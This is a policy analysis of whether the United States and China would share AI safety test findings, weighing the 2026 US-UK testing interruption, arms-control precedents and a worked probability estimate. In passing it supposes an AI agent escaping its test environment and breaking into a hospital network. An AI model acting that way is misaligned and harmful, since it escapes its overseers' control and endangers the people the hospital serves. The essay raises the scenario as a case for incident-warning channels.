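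Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals would find it easier to work together on methods for verifying claims about AI, and on common procedures such as how to report incidents, than on shared computing infrastructure or tests of models. Verification methods mostly check claims that someone has already made, so developing them need not reveal much that is new. There is still some risk, because a country could build a secret way to fake compliance into the method. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

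Joint testing is riskier, partly because a rival could use the testers' techniques to get more out of its own models. Even a good set of questions on a dangerous subject could give a hostile developer a target to train towards. These objections are weaker for tests of problems such as false or biased answers, which involve fewer state secrets.

These are the researchers' judgements, not experimental results, and they did not try to measure the benefits of each kind of cooperation. But rivals have cooperated in similar ways before. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which the United States and Russia have since left, countries could fly over each other's territory with cameras and other sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance. The host could inspect the aircraft before it took off. Before anyone used the equipment, the two sides had limited what it could reveal, as with an information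 barrier.

In the early 1960s the United States went further and shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States would also have suffered if an unauthorised Soviet launch had started a war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI developer could share a general method for preventing misuse for similar reasons. It would have to be more careful with the details of its filters, because an attacker could use those details to work out what the filters miss.

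## Can the experience of two allies predict what rivals would share?

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a nuclear lock, so distrust doesn't rule out sharing. There is almost no direct evidence on how often rivals would share findings from AI tests, because governments only began such testing in 2023 and no rivals have announced an exchange of results. The American and British institutes are the best-documented pair, but their history can support opposite predictions about rivals, depending on whether one emphasizes the interruption of September 2026 or the recovery a few weeks later.

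### The pessimistic argument

The argument that rivals will share little runs roughly as follows:

1. Britain is among the states that the United States trusts most.
2. Even so, the White House asked American companies to keep new models from British testers.
3. Rivals trust each other less than these two countries do.
4. The less two governments trust each other, the less they share about dangerous AI.
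5. Therefore, rivals will share less than the United States and Britain do.

One pair of countries can't show that governments share less as trust falls, even though few people would deny that Britain is a trusted ally and that rivals trust each other less. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the White House announced an incident channel with China on 25 September 2026, one day after Politico revealed the request about British testers. If trust alone decided what governments share, Washington would be unlikely to restrict an ally and open a channel to its main rival in the same week.

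A pessimist can answer that models and alerts are very different, and that for any one kind of material, less trust still means less sharing. This argument is more plausible but narrower, because an interruption in access to models is then little evidence about the sharing of warnings or test scores.

The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. The British gave the Americans a working jailbreak in 2024, but rivals could warn each other about a catastrophe while sharing far less.

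The published pessimists don't quite make this argument. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from the interruption that the UK institute "can no longer take privileged access for granted", but they are writing about British policy and don't extend the lesson to rivals. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, is pessimistic about cooperation between the United States and China for a different reason. Both want to avoid a catastrophe, Kreps said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but both also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Her reasoning is based on the rivalry and doesn't depend on British testers having lost access.

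### Models, results and older channels

The White House asked companies to hold back models, but there is no report that it stopped the two institutes from exchanging results. A government can withhold its most sensitive material and still share the rest. The interruption is therefore poor evidence about whether governments, even allies, would share test findings. It is even weaker evidence about China, which has no known arrangement to test unreleased American models and so had no access that could be interrupted.

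The pessimist's best reply is that Washington objected to a fairly mild form of access, since British testers don't usually receive a copy of the model. Stan reported that the senior official who defended the request also cited the developers' nationality. Nationality has nothing to do with security, and a government that thinks this way about models could easily think the same way about test results.

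The reply has some merit, but the official was defending a delay. Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle, so it assumed partners would eventually receive them. Washington has announced no such plan for China. The allies disagreed about when British testers should get a model, but rivals would first have to decide whether to share anything, so the allies' experience is of little use in predicting what rivals would do.

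The two governments have older channels for sharing findings, which is another reason not to read too much into the interruption. An American partner passed the cryptography finding of December 2026 to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, apparently without involving the AI institutes. If intelligence agencies handle the most serious findings, the two governments may have kept sharing them in September while their AI testers were at odds.

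The allies' older security channels make their relationship look sturdier and the gap between allies and rivals look wider, which supports pessimism about what rivals would share. Britain and the United States could fall back on an 80-year-old intelligence partnership. The United States and China have hotlines that their militaries and leaders use in crises, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. A hotline can carry a warning, but it isn't suited to sending transcripts for specialists to study.

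### A lopsided relationship

The leading models are American, so the White House could keep them from Britain with little immediate harm to the United States. Britain had no frontier models of its own to withhold in return. Two rivals that both build advanced models, however, would each have findings the other wanted, and each could retaliate if the other stopped sharing. A government may therefore be less ready to break off an exchange with an equal than the British case suggests.

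An exchange of test results between the United States and China would favour China, which is one of the risks that Bucknall and colleagues identify. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the best American models at hacking and, more importantly, its developer planned to let anyone download it. Chinese test results on such a model would be of little use to the United States because the US institute can test it without asking China, whereas China can't test an unreleased American model on its own.

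Rivals have a stronger reason to share information about accidents than about test results. If an AI agent in a Shanghai laboratory escapes its test environment, American testers can't discover this by downloading the model afterwards, so someone in China has to tell them. Chinese testers depend on Americans in the same way. This may be why the two governments have agreed on a channel for incidents, even though they show no sign of exchanging test results.

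### The hopeful argument

Optimists can point out that the partnership has outlasted a change of governing party in both countries. The institutes kept working together after the US government suspended a wider technology deal, and when it restricted British access, it reversed the decision within weeks. On this view, the institutes cooperate because the work is useful to both, whoever is in office, and rivals could cooperate for the same reason.

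Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, comes closest to holding this position. According to CEPA, he called the American partnership "very robust" and could imagine governments sharing safety warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. But he was speaking before the interruption, which casts doubt on how robust the partnership was. He also said only that he could imagine such warnings, not that he expected them.

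Surviving an election is also an easy test for allies. Britain and the United States have been close under governments of every party since the Second World War, so it would have been more surprising if a change of government had ended the institutes' work. Access returned after a British minister lobbied for it, and a Chinese minister could hardly expect the same hearing in Washington. The restored access was only permission for companies to share their models.

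A better version of the argument leaves Britain out. In November 2024, as Bucknall and colleagues note, the American and Chinese leaders agreed to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Contact between the rivals therefore also survived a change of American president, and it widened from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general. This is more relevant to what rivals will do than any dealings between Washington and London, although neither agreement is known to require anyone to disclose a test result.

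Scientists have been less constrained than governments. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and stayed ahead in their data, which exclude 2023 and 2024 as incomplete. Those papers are public, so writing them takes little trust between governments. Still, a prediction based on how much the governments trusted each other would have wrongly ranked Britain above China.

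### A reason to warn a rival

Rivals have a motive to share test findings that close allies mostly lack, which is to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American AI agent got out of a test and broke into a British hospital's network, London would probably assume it was an accident. Beijing might take the same break-in at a Chinese hospital for an American attack and respond, so a prompt explanation would matter much more to Beijing than to London.

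Bessent said one purpose of the new dialogue with China was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Reuters story *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The idea is older than the agreement. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) argued that the two countries could look to the past for ways to reduce the risk.

One such precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren use it as a guide in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit, and they do not list trust as a condition.

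The history of hotlines between the United States and China is discouraging, however. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a collision near Hainan Island in 2001. China did not use the defence telephone link during the disputes over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and a Chinese balloon in 2023. Even in calm periods, a call on that link requires 48 hours' notice, in which time an AI agent could do a great deal of damage.

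Logogram also points out that the two governments have no shared definition of an AI incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November 2026, public statements didn't specify who would staff the new channel or what should happen after an alert. This objection is serious because a channel that stops working in a political crisis will be unavailable when a misunderstanding is most dangerous.

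China cancelled its maritime talks with the US in August 2022 over the Pelosi visit, and they resumed about 20 months later, in April 2024. Rivals, too, can evidently resume contact after a break, so the fact that two allies did so doesn't tell us much about how allies differ from rivals. The break in the maritime talks was far longer than the British testers' loss of access, so the difference may be in how long the breaks last.

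The two governments also seem to be keeping the subject narrow. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington left chip export controls out of its proposal. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, but Trump and Xi still met three days later. In an interview soon after attending that meeting, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" but said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. It is too early to know whether the two governments will keep these issues separate when tensions are higher.

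None of this amounts to sharing test findings. The other side may notice an incident on its own. But a test showing that an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen causes no incident, so the government that holds the result can keep quiet without much risk of embarrassment. EconoTimes reports that Bessent said either side should be able to send warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That would at least get governments used to admitting faults in their own companies' products.

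### How little an agreement might need

Some useful agreements don't require governments to share test findings. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the US and China don't need to share model weights, source code or classified data. It proposes that before any AI system supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions, it should undergo tests designed for that use, for example to find out whether it is biased towards escalation. Each country could run those tests alone and keep the scores to itself.

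The United States and China may soon go a little further. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They would be sharing methods, which is also most of what the ten members of the International Network share. The exchange would help each government find dangers in its own companies' models without revealing what the other had found.

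The value of such agreements is open to doubt. If China promises to test its military systems, the United States still doesn't know whether it did so or whether the systems passed. There is no public account of how either country would check that the other keeps humans involved in military decisions. Some testing methods are also unsafe to share, because test questions about weapons can themselves reveal secrets.

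Warning a rival about an unreleased model can expose the model to theft, even if the warning includes no technical details. An American official who told Beijing that a new model could break into banks would also be telling Beijing which model was worth stealing. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK institute, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. The official could leave out the model's name or wait until after the release, but the warning would then be vaguer or later. The risk of theft seems a better reason than the British interruption to doubt that rivals will warn each other about unreleased models.

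A third country might carry some messages between rivals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the UK institute could be an honest broker on technical questions because it belongs to neither AI superpower. That might work for methods. But the institute depends on American companies for access to their models and would need their consent to share findings about those models, so Beijing might reasonably doubt its independence and Washington its discretion.

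### How far one case can move an estimate

Invented figures can illustrate how much the interruption and the recovery should change someone's mind. Suppose that, before September 2026, someone saw a 20% chance that distrustful states would regularly share sensitive test findings if they had the means.

The interruption is evidence against distrustful states sharing findings only if it was more likely in a world where they wouldn't share. Suppose its probability was 0.5 if they wouldn't and 0.3 if they would. The figures are fairly close because a request like the White House's has many possible causes, including domestic politics, that have little to do with how rivals behave. Suppose also that, after the interruption, the probability of a quick restoration was 0.8 if distrustful states would share and 0.6 if they wouldn't.

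It is easiest to follow the calculation by imagining 1,000 possible worlds:

1. Distrustful states would share in 200 of the worlds and wouldn't in the other 800.
2. The interruption happens in 60 of the 200 (30%) and in 400 of the 800 (50%). That leaves 460 worlds, and 60 out of 460 is 13%.
3. Access quickly returns in 48 of the 60 (80%) and in 240 of the 400 (60%). That leaves 288 worlds, and 48 out of 288 is about 17%.

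After a dramatic month, the estimate has fallen from 20% to 17%. The starting estimate affects the result far more than the month's events do. With the same four probabilities, someone who began at 50% would end at about 44% and someone who began at 5% would end at about 4%, so they would still disagree almost as much as before.

The answer is also sensitive to how surprising the interruption would be if distrustful states were willing to share. The table changes only that figure:

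| Chance of the interruption if distrustful states would share | Estimate after the interruption | Estimate after the restoration |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% |
| 30% | 13% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 25% |

Someone who chooses 10% thinks that if even rivals were willing to share, close allies would almost never fall out over AI testing, and so sees the interruption as strong evidence against rivals being willing to share. Someone who chooses 50% thinks the interruption was equally likely either way and so treats it as no evidence. The quick restoration then leaves that person slightly more hopeful than at the start.

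The true figure is probably nearer the top of this range than the bottom, because the request was about models and the estimate is about findings. If it is 40%, the final estimate would be 21%, almost the same as the starting estimate. More evidence that the two allies share a lot would also barely change the estimate, since close allies would probably share a lot whether or not rivals would.

### What would be more telling?

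A disclosed case of one distrustful government warning another about an unreleased model would be much better evidence. Suppose the chance of such a disclosure over two years is 30% if distrustful states regularly share findings and 3% if they don't. A single case would raise the estimated probability that they regularly share from 17% to 67%. Two years without one would lower it only to about 13%, because governments could be sending warnings in secret, just as Washington kept quiet about the cryptography findings for months.

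A government gives up little by complaining about its rival's model, as American officials already do in public. It gives up much more by warning the rival about a danger in a model that its own country's companies built, and more still if it does so before the model's release.

The first serious quarrel after the US–China incident channel opens will also be evidence of whether rivals would share information. Experience with the older hotlines gives little reason to expect Beijing to answer an AI alert during a crisis over Taiwan, so an answer would support the case that rivals will share. If the channel goes unused, that case will lose its best current example. Routine meetings in the meantime are weak evidence, because governments that intend to share nothing can still hold them.

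A parliamentary inquiry or a former official might yet reveal whether the institutes kept exchanging findings in September 2026. If they did, the interruption was a dispute about models, and the pessimistic argument loses most of its support. If that exchange stopped too, the argument gets stronger, though its proponents would still have to explain why two rivals should behave like a powerful state and a dependent ally.

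Researchers could also look at countries that are neither close allies nor rivals of the United States. India, for example, works closely with the United States on some security matters but is not a treaty ally, and it also buys Russian weapons. If the US institute gave Indian testers detailed findings on a dangerous capability, that would show sharing doesn't require a relationship as close as the one with Britain. Several such cases, including ones where the institute refused to share, would begin to show how quickly sharing declines as trust declines, or whether it depends more on a common danger and what the other country can offer in return.
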